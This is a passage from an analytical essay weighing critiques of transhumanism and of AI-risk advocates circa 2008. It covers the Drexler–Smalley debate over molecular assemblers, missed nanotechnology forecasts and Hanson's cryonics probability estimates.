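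A reader, Nick Tarleton, replied in the comments that the arguments would still need an answer even if all of this were true. He agreed that dismissing whatever sounds religious is generally a good rule, but added that "reality is under no obligation to always conform to it". He saw it as largely a technical question whether a small group could build an AI that gave it a significant advantage over the rest of the world, and he thought Carrico had answered that question without considering it. Carrico responded that monks who debate how many angels fit on a pinhead also have a technical subject, with clever participants and real insights, and that an outsider can assess its standing without joining the monastery.

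That comparison works only if the outsider has some independent reason to think the subject has no substance. In a 2009 post, Carrico gave his reasons: serious peer-reviewed publications did not cite de Grey, Drexler or Yudkowsky, their projects had no serious grant money, and no scientific consensus had formed around their assumptions. Facts like these are relevant and an outsider can check them, but they are stronger evidence about nanotechnology than about AI. Smalley had published technical objections to assemblers, whereas Carrico offered no comparable examination of the argument about machine goals. In 2007, another commenter had asked him in what year public discussion of nuclear weapons would first have been useful, and that year would have passed before a consensus formed.

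Carrico's main concern was political. He thought that talk of a distant, transformed future produced hype and fear in the present, encouraged elitism, and did nothing to help people working on actual problems in medicine, manufacturing or network security. This objection does not depend on any failed forecast, but it concerns the effects of the warnings, which could be bad even if the warnings were true.

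The 2008 observer could also have read a more mainstream assessment in *IEEE Spectrum*, which devoted much of its June issue to the singularity. Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), which announced the issue, complained of "too much fixation on death avoidance" in the debate. In the lead essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette described the hope of uploading one's mind into a computer as part of a long history of yearning to transcend death. He recalled that people also called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". This argument from motive applies much better to hopes of uploading or revival than to warnings about AI.

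The science journalist John Horgan instead appealed to expertise. *The Consciousness Conundrum* (Horgan, 2008) describes neuroscience as a thriving field, whose professional society had grown from 500 members in 1970 to almost 40,000, but which still had fundamental things to learn about the brain. Horgan noted that singularity enthusiasts tended to be computer specialists, such as Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil, and that specialists in real brains found their predictions naive. One such specialist, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, stressed that every brain is unique and keeps changing in response to experience.

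This is a fair use of experts, and strong evidence against copying minds into computers by 2030, the latest date that Horgan took from Vinge. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because an engineer might build a machine that outperforms people without copying a brain. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not specify how anyone would build the first such machine. After reading Horgan, observers who expected AI to come from brain research should have predicted a later date, but those who expected it to come from some other kind of programming had less reason to do so.

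In a short comment for the same report, the psychologist Steven Pinker recalled the domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars that futurists had promised when he was a child, and said that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely. He was drawing on the record of futurism in general, most of it older than the Extropians. His warning is useful, though he listed no successes to set against the failures. The issue was not one-sided. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a contemporary post about its contents, also lists Hanson on the economics of the singularity and Vinge on how to spot it coming.

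### Reputation as a practical cost

Two years later, a graduate student in mathematics argued that an idea's associations could harm it even if they were no evidence against it. The student posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) on LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing for Overcoming Bias. "Existential risk" means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The student thought that people who hear Yudkowsky make one incredible claim come to dislike all his claims, including those about existential risk. Others who never heard the claim then avoid the subject because they don't want to be associated with it. The student thought both effects occur "whether or not the speakers' claims are valid".

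The offending claim in the student's example was Yudkowsky's statement about who would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" if a meteorite hit him. It was not about cryonics or nanotechnology. The student concluded that donations to the Singularity Institute probably increased existential risk, and advised donors to withhold money until its staff were more careful about what they said. Carl Shulman, who also wrote on these risks, thought the Institute's overall effect was positive. In a note added in 2014, the student wrote that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute, and that the concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed.

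Cryonics came up in the comments, where readers argued about whether LessWrong was a cult. One commenter, working through the sociologist Eileen Barker's list of warning signs, counted it against the community that many members had signed up for cryonics on the advice of people like Yudkowsky and Hanson, and that many trusted Yudkowsky's conclusions without being able to follow the mathematics. Another replied that most people on the site had not signed up, and that other readers had welcomed disagreement about it. Both were addressing whether members copied their opinions from a leader, like the follower in Goldman's example of the guru, which doesn't depend on whether cryonics works.

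Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had written for *Extropy* in the 1990s, questioned the reasoning rather than the reputation. In 2012 he warned against "Pascal's scams", movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God. A 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion has an expected value of $1 million, but this calculation assumes that the odds are as well defined as a lottery's. Szabo argued that in practice a low probability estimate almost always reflects poor evidence, so multiplying it by a huge payoff gives a false impression of precision. He confirmed that he was talking about singularitarians, including Hanson.

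In the LessWrong discussion of his post, *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, one commenter called this a terrible misrepresentation. The Institute's staff had explicitly rejected appeals to tiny probabilities, and argued that an AI catastrophe was quite probable. A critic answered that it also has to be probable that their work would prevent it. Another commenter's comparison makes the point clearer when written as a formula:

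benefit of funding = harm × [P(catastrophe with low funding) − P(catastrophe with high funding)]

If the probability of a catastrophe is 50% with or without a donation, the donation has no benefit, even if the danger is real. Someone could therefore accept every part of the AI risk claim and still refuse to give the Institute money. Szabo's argument is stronger as advice to donors than as a reason to think AI is safe.

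Defenders also pointed out that physics rules out perpetual motion machines, whereas nobody knew of anything that ruled out progress on Friendly AI. That is true, but not knowing that a project is impossible does not make it likely to succeed. Much of the remaining argument was about what to compare the Institute with. One critic grouped it with "prophetic groups" that ask for money, while a defender compared it to the nuclear activists of the 1930s and the environmentalists of the 1950s. Both writers assumed most of what they wanted to prove when they chose these comparisons.

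### One bundle or seven beliefs?

The best-known recent criticism of this kind comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Cosmism is close to Extropianism. The rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky's writing, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible using reason and evidence, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

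Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024. They ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence at all. As DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their answer, the values behind much of this effort have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that has no defined purpose. The historical argument concerns association, but the engineering objection does not depend on any link to transhumanist groups such as the Extropy Institute. It also resembles the AI risk claim, since the concern in both is that people are building machines they cannot show to be safe.

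Torres also argues that AI risk advocates took a moral premise from transhumanism. In an interview with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres said that the first definition of existential risk covered anything that might prevent a "posthuman civilization". Torres has also criticised Bostrom's calculation that, if the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, even a minuscule reduction in existential risk is worth more than billions of existing people.

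This premise was shared, and anyone who rejects it should reject the calculation. But the premise affects how bad a catastrophe would be, not how likely it is, and the case for preventing one doesn't depend on it. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of imminent extinction by one in a thousand saves eight million lives on average, without counting future people. The 2008 observer would also have come across this premise less often than a reader does today. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* in those years, remembered hearing mostly about life extension and other enhancements, not about sacrificing present people for future ones. Torres said this sounded right.

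Torres also conceded that many people in Silicon Valley would not call themselves transhumanists, that transhumanists differ widely in their politics, and that the acronym is partly meant "to gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements. Torres was very sceptical of an intelligence explosion and would have bet against a singularity by 2045, though this was in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. That scepticism counts directly against part of the AI risk claim. The acronym adds nothing to it, because the scepticism depends on what AI systems can do and on whether climate change disrupts research.

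James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied that critics had invented a toxic bundle of ideologies and a cabal to promote it. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they called the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments". They were still making the case two years later, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They were in effect accusing Gebru and Torres of guilt by association. That charge is fair against anyone who uses the label to show that AI is not dangerous, but less fair to the historical argument, because the links between the movements are real and several of the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In its simplified guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, Globaia notes that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies driving the race to build general AI, and that not everyone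 associated with those ideologies accepts every part of them.

In a more detailed reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agrees that the term identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres often treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them, whereas plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay will lead to deaths. Torres and Gebru put both men in the bundle. If people in the same bundle hold opposite views on the danger of AI, then membership is very weak evidence about whether a person's view is right.

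Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is "about factual matters", chiefly whether AI might drive humanity extinct within decades. This is slightly overstated, since people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about how much to sacrifice for future generations. But Brennan does identify the question that a history of ideas can't settle. Such a history is also easy to turn against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces their own talk of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming paradise, to theological debates of the early and mid-20th century, so if an idea's origins could refute it, the critics would be refuted too.

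Recent books and papers still mix the two kinds of argument. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker treats superintelligent AI, the settlement of space and the defeat of death as parts of one ideology of salvation through technology. He raises scientific objections to each, such as the radiation and poisonous soil on Mars. The conditions on Mars are good reasons not to settle there, but they have no bearing on what a machine would do with a badly chosen goal.

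Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, links speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. Some of his evidence concerns only the conduct of individuals, including a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996 and the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. He also objects that intelligence has no precise definition and that there is no precedent for calibrating a forecast of superintelligence. This problem is equally serious for people who make confident predictions and people who confidently dismiss the danger.

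Grba's most direct objection to the AI risk claim is less successful. He sees no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would define domination for itself and make it its ultimate purpose. But Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine would seek resources as a means to whatever purpose it already had. To answer that, Grba would have to show that more resources would not help, or that the machine would not pursue them.

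### What would failed nanotechnology or cryonics add?

If chemists proved assemblers impossible and neuroscientists proved that freezing destroys all of a person's memories, some of these criticisms would become much stronger, but others would not change.

| Criticism | What it relies on | Effect of the two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lanier on software | A premise about computers | None |
| Carrico on missing experts | The judgment of established science | Stronger, because the experts' neglect would look justified |
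| Zorpette on the fear of death | The believers' motives | Stronger for cryonics and uploading, but hardly for AI danger |
| Horgan on the brain | A premise about copying minds | Slightly stronger for uploading |
| Pinker on past forecasts | The track record of futurism | Stronger, with two more failures to list |
| *Existential Risk and Public Relations* | The reactions of audiences | A higher practical cost, but no effect on the truth of the claim |
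| Szabo on Pascal's scams | A premise about poor evidence | Little |
| Gebru and Torres on values | A moral judgment | None |
| Grba on funding | The interests of the AI industry | None |

If someone built a working assembler, Carrico's appeal to the scientific consensus would look much weaker, and Pinker would have to take one item off his list. But the moral objection to transhumanism would become more urgent, because people would be closer to being able to remake the human body. Critics who object to the movement's values therefore don't need to show that its forecasts failed, and those failures would not make the values any worse.

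The funding objection bears more on whether the warnings are true than the moral objection does, because money can bias research. Grba points out that leading AI companies warn of extreme dangers and then argue that only firms with strong internal controls, such as themselves, should have a licence to build the most advanced systems. Anyone judging such a warning today should allow for the companies' financial interest. Such interests were much weaker in 2008. The Singularity Institute had some reason to exaggerate, because it depended on donors who took its warnings seriously, but it was tiny and had no AI product to sell.

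A refutation of nanotechnology could count directly against an AI scenario that relies on it, without any inference about the people who believed in it. Lanier describes a fear that the computer scientist Bill Joy had made famous in *Wired* magazine, in which intelligent machines learn to manufacture things at the molecular scale, reproduce themselves and displace humanity. If molecular assemblers are impossible, that scenario is impossible too. The wider claim that AI could cause a catastrophe would then depend on how many other ways a hostile machine would have to cause one.

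## How did the nanotechnology forecasts turn out?

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and the dates that five researchers gave for one in a 1995 magazine poll have all passed. Believers in molecular nanotechnology claimed that the laws of physics allow assemblers, that engineers would build them by a certain date, and that they would be dangerous. The missed dates count against the second claim, but assemblers could still be possible, and the warnings about them could be sound even if nobody ever builds one.

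### Why an assembler has to copy itself

*Nanotech* (Platt, 1993) described a robot arm of about four million atoms that Merkle and Drexler were designing on a computer. An arm like this would carry a reactive molecule to the object under construction and hold it in place until it bonded, a process Drexler called mechanosynthesis. He expected such devices to perform about a million operations a second.

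That is still far too slow for one arm to make anything useful. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms, and an arm that placed a million of them every second would need 19 billion years. Finishing within an hour would take about 170 trillion arms. The proposed solution was to have the first arm build a second, have those two build two more, and keep doubling until there were enough, which would take 48 doublings. Both the promise of almost free goods and the fear of machines that multiply out of control depended on this doubling.

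The arms also had to be tiny. The chemist Richard Smalley, whose objections to assemblers later became famous, made this point in a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Billions of assemblers a thousandth of a millimetre across would fit in a coffee cup, but far fewer would fit if each took up a cubic centimetre, and they would need years to make something one atom at a time.

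### Which dates had passed by 2008?

In August 1995 *Wired* magazine published five researchers' estimates of when somebody would build a molecular assembler.

| Forecaster | Date for an assembler | Had the date passed by the end of 2008? |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley, chemist | 2000 | Yes |
| Robert Birge, chemist | 2005 | Yes |
| J. Storrs Hall, computer scientist | 2010 | No |
| Eric Drexler | 2015 | No |
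| Donald Brenner, materials scientist | 2025 | No |

Smalley gave the earliest date. He would soon be Drexler's chief critic, but in the mid-1990s he was still an admirer. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he gave Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University while promoting a nanotechnology centre there. He also hoped to make "nanofingers" out of carbon nanotubes and use two of them like chopsticks to pick up atoms. By 1997 he had decided that the fingers were the problem, and he told Pescovitz there was "no sensible way of telling" when the technology would take off. He deserves credit for changing his mind when he saw a technical difficulty, but his original estimate missed by more than any of the others, if the error is counted up to today.

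By 2008, only Smalley's and Birge's dates had passed. Smalley was not a transhumanist, and he won a Nobel Prize the year after the poll. Drexler's date was still seven years away, so the poll gave an observer in 2008 little evidence that transhumanist forecasts had failed. The two misses were better evidence that laboratory scientists, too, could be badly wrong about how soon a new technology would arrive.

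Drexler had given an earlier date, but more tentatively than some later accounts suggest. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1992, its chairman, Al Gore, asked how far off the technology was. Drexler said he knew how to calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual answer when pressed, which Reason reports as "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications". Some journalists turned this into a prediction that the applications would arrive by 2007.

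Someone can say an event would not be surprising while giving it only a 30% chance. The end of 2007 was therefore a mild embarrassment for Drexler, and much weaker evidence against his judgment than a missed deadline would have been. He also pushed his estimates back. In 1992 he thought that large-scale applications might exist in 2007, but three years later he expected the assembler, which would have to come first, only in 2015. Merkle was similarly cautious in 1993, when he told Platt that real results might come in about twenty years if people made the right decisions.

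The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small advocacy group founded in December 2002, made much bolder forecasts. It expected "nanofactories", desktop machines that would use molecular tools to build finished products. It originally forecast that the technology might exist by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. In a post titled *Predicting the Future*, Treder (2006) repeated the last two dates and said that the group had solid grounds for them. He also advised readers to trust predictions less the further ahead they look.

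Little more than a year later, the group had changed its dates. In *CRN at Five Years Old*, Treder (2008) wrote that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010 to 2015, more plausibly by 2015 to 2020, and almost certainly by 2020 to 2025. The group's "almost certain" date was 17 years away when it published its first forecast in early 2003, and the end of its new range was still 17 years away five years later. Treder presented this as good news because mainstream scientists had meanwhile moved from "never" to perhaps 2030, which brought their forecasts closer to the group's. A careful reader in 2008 could instead have concluded that the group had been very confident about a date and then moved it before finding out whether it was right.

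The group's director of research, Chris Phoenix, had allowed more time. In a 2003 article that The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarises, he saw "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only one. The three-decade forecast runs to 2033, so it is still open. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to combat poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease, and that forecast has a few years left.

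CRN's final deadline passed at the end of 2025 without the technology arriving. If "almost certainly" meant 95%, the group had given this outcome a 5% probability. A sceptic who thought in 2008 that the technology had a 20% chance of arriving by 2025 had given the same outcome 80%. The result therefore favours the sceptic's judgment over the group's by 16 to 1. This is a serious failure, but the 2008 observer could not have known about it. The observer could see how confident the group was and whether anybody had the evidence to justify that confidence.

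One defence of the missed dates is that the forecasters assumed a large research effort that never took place. Drexler complained in 2003 that American progress had been held back by the "dangerous illusion" that the work was infeasible. Merkle's forecast did depend on people making the right decisions, so it remains untested because they didn't fund the project. But CRN called its forecast almost certain without attaching any such condition, so it should have allowed for the chance that nobody would pay for the work.

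### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

By the end of 2008, the best-known dispute about whether assemblers were possible was between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and three more letters followed. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed all four that December in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003).

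Smalley had two objections to a robot that builds things by picking up atoms. The first was that its fingers would be too fat. He had explained to Pescovitz that a chemical reaction critically involves ten or twenty atoms near the one being added. Each can move in three directions, so a machine would have to control as many as 60 separate motions. The fingers needed to do this would themselves be made of atoms, and they would not all fit. The second objection was that the fingers would be too sticky, so an atom that bonded to one might not come off in the right place.

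Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose own bonds would hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but used it to argue against him. He argued that enzymes need water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water, and that biology cannot make steel, copper or crystalline silicon. He said that if Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, he should explain it, because chemists had been missing it for centuries.

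Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in what he called "machine-phase" chemistry. Molecules in a liquid collide at random, and many of the collisions cause unwanted reactions. A machine that controls where each molecule goes can prevent most of those collisions. He claimed that, for suitably chosen molecules, the reactions would be as reliable as a computer's digital switches, and cited the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

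In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He said he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed the idea was impossible, which does not follow.

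Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley could not show that the actual proposal needed them. But Smalley's last objection was a good one. The proposal required a large set of reactions that a machine could carry out by position alone, and calculations on a few of them could not establish that enough existed. Settling the question required experiments. Smalley still insisted in the same letter that nobody could build an assembler on Drexler's principles. He had seen no convincing argument that many such reactions existed, but even an observer who knew little chemistry could see that this did not prove there were few.

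Both men also had interests in the outcome. Smalley was a leading advocate of federal funding for nanotechnology, and he feared that talk of its dangers would turn the public against it. Drexler chaired an institute devoted to his version of nanotechnology. Not every sceptic had studied Drexler's proposal. When Platt asked Edward Wolf, the first president of a national nanofabrication laboratory at Cornell, about it, Wolf said he could not comment because he had not considered the work important enough to read.

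### The National Research Council's verdict

Drexler had called for an independent scientific review, and in 2003 Congress ordered something close to one, a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, included its answer in *A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review of federal nanotechnology research. The chapter, *Molecular Self-Assembly*, followed a workshop of experts and went beyond Congress's question to consider systems that could build complex products with molecular precision.

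In self-assembly, molecules jostle about until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water does when it freezes into ice. The committee found that this already worked for materials and simple devices. It did not expect the same process to make very complex objects, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. If each part has a small probability *p* of going wrong and there are *n* parts, then

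P(no mistakes) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

Merkle and Drexler's four-million-atom arm shows how demanding this is. If a process misplaced one atom in a million, only about 2% of the arms would be perfect, compared with more than 99% if it misplaced one in a billion. Cells and factories deal with errors by sorting, purifying and correcting as they go, and Drexler's design relied on redundancy so that a few faulty parts would not matter.

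The committee said that the technical arguments for Drexler's proposal used accepted science, but that experimenters had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas. To make large objects, his proposed machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and nearly perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that what the machines could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to contemporary studies of space elevators. Engineers built Tsiolkovsky's rockets about half a century after his paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

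Smalley had told Drexler that enzymes can work only in water, but the committee pointed out in its chapter that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. This showed that Smalley, the leading critic, had been too sure about the chemistry, though it did not show that an assembler would work.

Drexler's supporters welcomed the result. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* accurately emphasised the committee's recommendation in its title. But Treder went much further in 2008, writing that his group and its allies had apparently "won the argument" about feasibility. Two years earlier, the committee had reported that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it was too early to predict what such systems could do.

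This should have affected the observer's view of the dates as well, because someone who does not know how fast, accurate or efficient a machine can be has no basis for saying that it will almost certainly exist by 2020. In the year of the *Wired* poll, Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) had similarly warned in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that much basic research remained before anyone could realistically assess whether many of the ideas were viable. The Council's committee did make one extrapolation, that chip makers would be working at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046, if the smallest features they could print kept halving in size every five years. The committee immediately added that the actual course depended on many factors nobody could predict.

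A 1993 forecast in *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of old predictions, extrapolated from trends in miniaturisation to predict devices of molecular dimensions "around 2015". Similar dates appeared outside the transhumanist movement. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* predicted networks of molecular devices after 2015 to 2020, possibly leading to extraordinarily small computers and robots. These would not necessarily be assemblers, but the timing was similarly optimistic.

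The observer therefore had grounds to trust people less if they were certain about dates, even before any of CRN's dates had passed. The observer had no comparable grounds for treating the belief that assemblers were physically possible as an error, because the Council's committee, the most authoritative body to examine the question, had called it unresolved.

### Were assemblers dangerous?

Drexler worried about the dangers of nanotechnology from the beginning, and *Reason* reports that they kept him from talking about the idea for three or four years after he had it. In *Engines of Creation* he warned that replicating assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". The best-known threat was "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape and consume the living world as raw material. Another was deliberate use, and a 1999 profile in *MIT Technology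 Review* mentioned his warning that nanoweapons could cause mass destruction. Phoenix's 2003 list of dangers included an unstable arms race, terrorism, constant surveillance and economic disruption.

Drexler's changes to the design made the accident less likely. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes how he replaced the swarms of cooperating assemblers in his first book with a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven. He told Smalley in 2003 that such a factory would contain no "roaming, replicating nanobots", and in 2004 he and Phoenix published a paper on the advantages of this design. A machine that is fixed to a desk and needs purified chemicals cannot spread through a forest and consume it. It could still make weapons or more factories, so the change did little to prevent deliberate misuse.

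By 2008, then, advocates had revised part of the warning for technical reasons, without waiting for an accident. The rest was conditional, and remains so:

P(catastrophe) = P(somebody builds assemblers) × P(catastrophe if they do)

A missed date can lower the probability that someone will build assemblers, at least in the near future. It is not evidence about the probability of disaster if they are built, which depends on what the machines could do and who controlled them. If nobody ever builds an assembler, that warning will never be tested. It would be wrong to count grey goo among Drexler's failed predictions, because his warning was conditional on someone building assemblers.

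### Molecular nanotechnology in 2026

In *Nanotechnology* (1995), a page on his website, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that he expected molecular machines to turn the world upside down. In March 2004 he added that he no longer believed it. In July 2026 he wrote that the years since he read Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, around 1990, "were not kind to the vision". Molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but it has not developed as Drexler expected. Even the people Drexler inspired have mostly ended up doing something wetter and more random, closer to ordinary chemistry than to rigid machines built atom by atom. Shalizi does not think this happened because scientists were too stupid or conservative to see the point.

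Drexler's own argument that the revolution was almost inevitable suggests another reason. As *Reason* explains it, there were several routes to an assembler, including protein engineering, microscopes that move atoms, and self-assembly. Each route offered rewards along the way, so researchers would make progress even if they did not care about the final goal. The early steps did bring rewards, but a researcher who can get a better drug or laser from the first few steps has no need to take the rest. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics gave little explicit attention to the goal itself, although fields that might lead to it, such as DNA nanotechnology, were active.

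Shalizi still strongly recommends *Engines of Creation*. He calls it a model of "intellectually serious speculation" and thinks that actual nanotechnology would have come later, or not at all, without it. He has some support from Smalley, who told Drexler in 2003 that reading the book had started his own work in the field. The science writer Philip Ball draws a harsher lesson. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, he recalls that nanotechnology was supposed to change everything thirty years ago, and he warns readers not to let Silicon Valley's "magical thinking" trick them again. His warning is reasonable for promises and dates, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular machine is possible.

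Laboratory work has very slowly moved closer to what Drexler described. In 1989 researchers at IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's name. Such structures were weakly bonded and survived only at extremely low temperatures. By 2004 an Australian project could put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal, using a microscope tip to remove hydrogen atoms from the surface and chemical reactions to add the phosphorus.

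In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reported a more direct step. The experimenters used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can work on a surface one atom at a time, to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon. They then added further pairs, which formed carbon–carbon bonds with the ones already there. According to the paper, earlier experiments had achieved individual operations of this kind but had not used them to build extended bonded structures in a controlled way. The following month, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, covered both "donation" (adding atoms) and "abstraction" (removing them). One of the paper's 58 authors is Merkle, whom Platt had found designing robot arms on a screen 33 years earlier.

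Some long-time believers feel vindicated. In *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, posted to the Extropians' mailing list on May 30, Clark (2026) said that a paper published that week proved the sceptics wrong about sticky fingers. The carbon experiment answers part of that objection, since the tool has to let go of the carbon for the structure to grow. It does not answer Smalley's later objection, because it shows only one reliable reaction. It also leaves open the Council's questions about speed, error rates and efficiency. The experimenters used a laboratory microscope to add carbon atoms two at a time, which is still far from building an arm that can make a copy of itself.

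## Was cryonics advocacy a failed forecast?

Nobody has revived a person from cryonic storage, but the best-known advocates of cryonics in 2008 had not promised a revival by now. They treated it as a gamble in which a small chance of a very large benefit justified the price. Believers and sceptics both expected no revivals by 2026, so the lack of revivals is almost no evidence about who was right. Cryonicists also made forecasts with dates, mostly about ordinary medicine, and an observer could have checked those at the end of 2008.

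### One chance in fifteen

In *We Agree*, a December 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a typical American who expected to enjoy the future should sign up for cryonics even at a 5% chance of success. In four decades, about a thousand people had signed up, and cryonics organisations had frozen about a hundred. He thought the most likely kind of revival was emulation, in which people scan a preserved brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer.

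The following March he divided the chance of success into ten steps, each assuming the earlier ones succeeded. *Cryonics Probabilties*, a spreadsheet of such estimates, lists his figures. The last column below shows their running product.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation survives and its technology keeps improving | 0.8 | 80% |
| The cryonics organisation or its successors keep the person frozen | 0.8 | 64% |
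| Somebody is willing and allowed to pay for revival | 0.8 | 51% |
| Brain science has workable models of the relevant cells | 0.5 | 26% |
| Freezing preserved the details those models need | 0.8 | 20% |
| Cheap scanners can read those details | 0.8 | 16% |
| Software can reconstruct most of the broken connections | 0.8 | 13% |
| Cheap computers can run the whole model | 0.8 | 10% |
| The simulated life is worth living | 0.8 | 8.4% |
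| The customer can identify with the simulation as with a child | 0.8 | 6.7% |

The result is about one in fifteen. A reader's comment at Overcoming Bias quotes how Hanson valued the prize. Someone who earns $50,000 a year values each extra year of life at $100,000 and discounts later years by 2% annually. A very long life is then worth $100,000 / 0.02, or $5 million. Hanson halved this because the customer only half identifies with the revived person:

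value of signing up = 5% × $5 million × ½ = $125,000

That was about the highest price for cryonics at the time. With his own 6.7%, the value rises to about $168,000.

Much depends on when the discounting starts. Hanson began it at revival, which treats the wait as no loss to the frozen person. If revival took a century and the 2% applied throughout, the same gamble would be worth only about $17,000. The price is also disputed. *Would You Like Another Plate of This?*, an essay by a cryonicist, gives a guess of $500,000 to $750,000, including insurance, dues and other expenses, for someone who signs up at 35 for whole-body storage with Alcor, one of the main cryonics organisations. On Hanson's valuation, that person would need a 20% to 30% chance of revival to break even.

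People disagreed far more about the probabilities. One reader estimated ten figures, including 0.1% for workable brain models and 5% for adequate freezing, and concluded that the combined probability was around one in a billion. But the ten figures multiply to about one in seven million, which would make Hanson's gamble worth 34 cents. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying at Econlib (2008), put his chance of physical revival below one in a billion. He added that a copy of him, however accurate, would not count, an objection that no technical success could answer.

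Hanson's figures also shifted. In December he had called it more likely than not that emulation would work and that freezing would preserve enough information. Three months later, his probabilities for the five technical steps on his list multiplied to about 20%. Dividing an estimate into many steps can lower it without new evidence. In 2024, Hanson polled his followers for *Cryonics Chances* on Overcoming Bias. Their typical answers for the separate steps multiplied to about one-sixtieth of their typical answer for the total.

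Hanson's 80% chance for storage looks generous. On Metaculus' *Will the Cryonics Institute go bankrupt before any of their patients are revived?*, 41 forecasters put the probability of bankruptcy at 83%. Hanson had allowed for successors, which might rescue a bankrupt organisation's patients. Without any rescue, the chance for storage would fall to 17%, cutting the total to 1.4% and the value to about $36,000.

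Other cryonicists thought revival would depend on nanotechnology. In 1989, the physician Steven Harris estimated the chance of revival at between 1 in 7 and 1 in 435. His list of requirements included molecular assemblers, and he was 90% to 98% sure that physical law allowed them. Clark (2024), in *Fwd: Cryonics Chances*, told the Extropians' list that he would not be interested in cryonics without nanotechnology. For people who reasoned this way, overconfidence about nanotechnology and about cryonics should count as one error, though Hanson's list of requirements did not depend on assemblers.

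### The medicine of 2008

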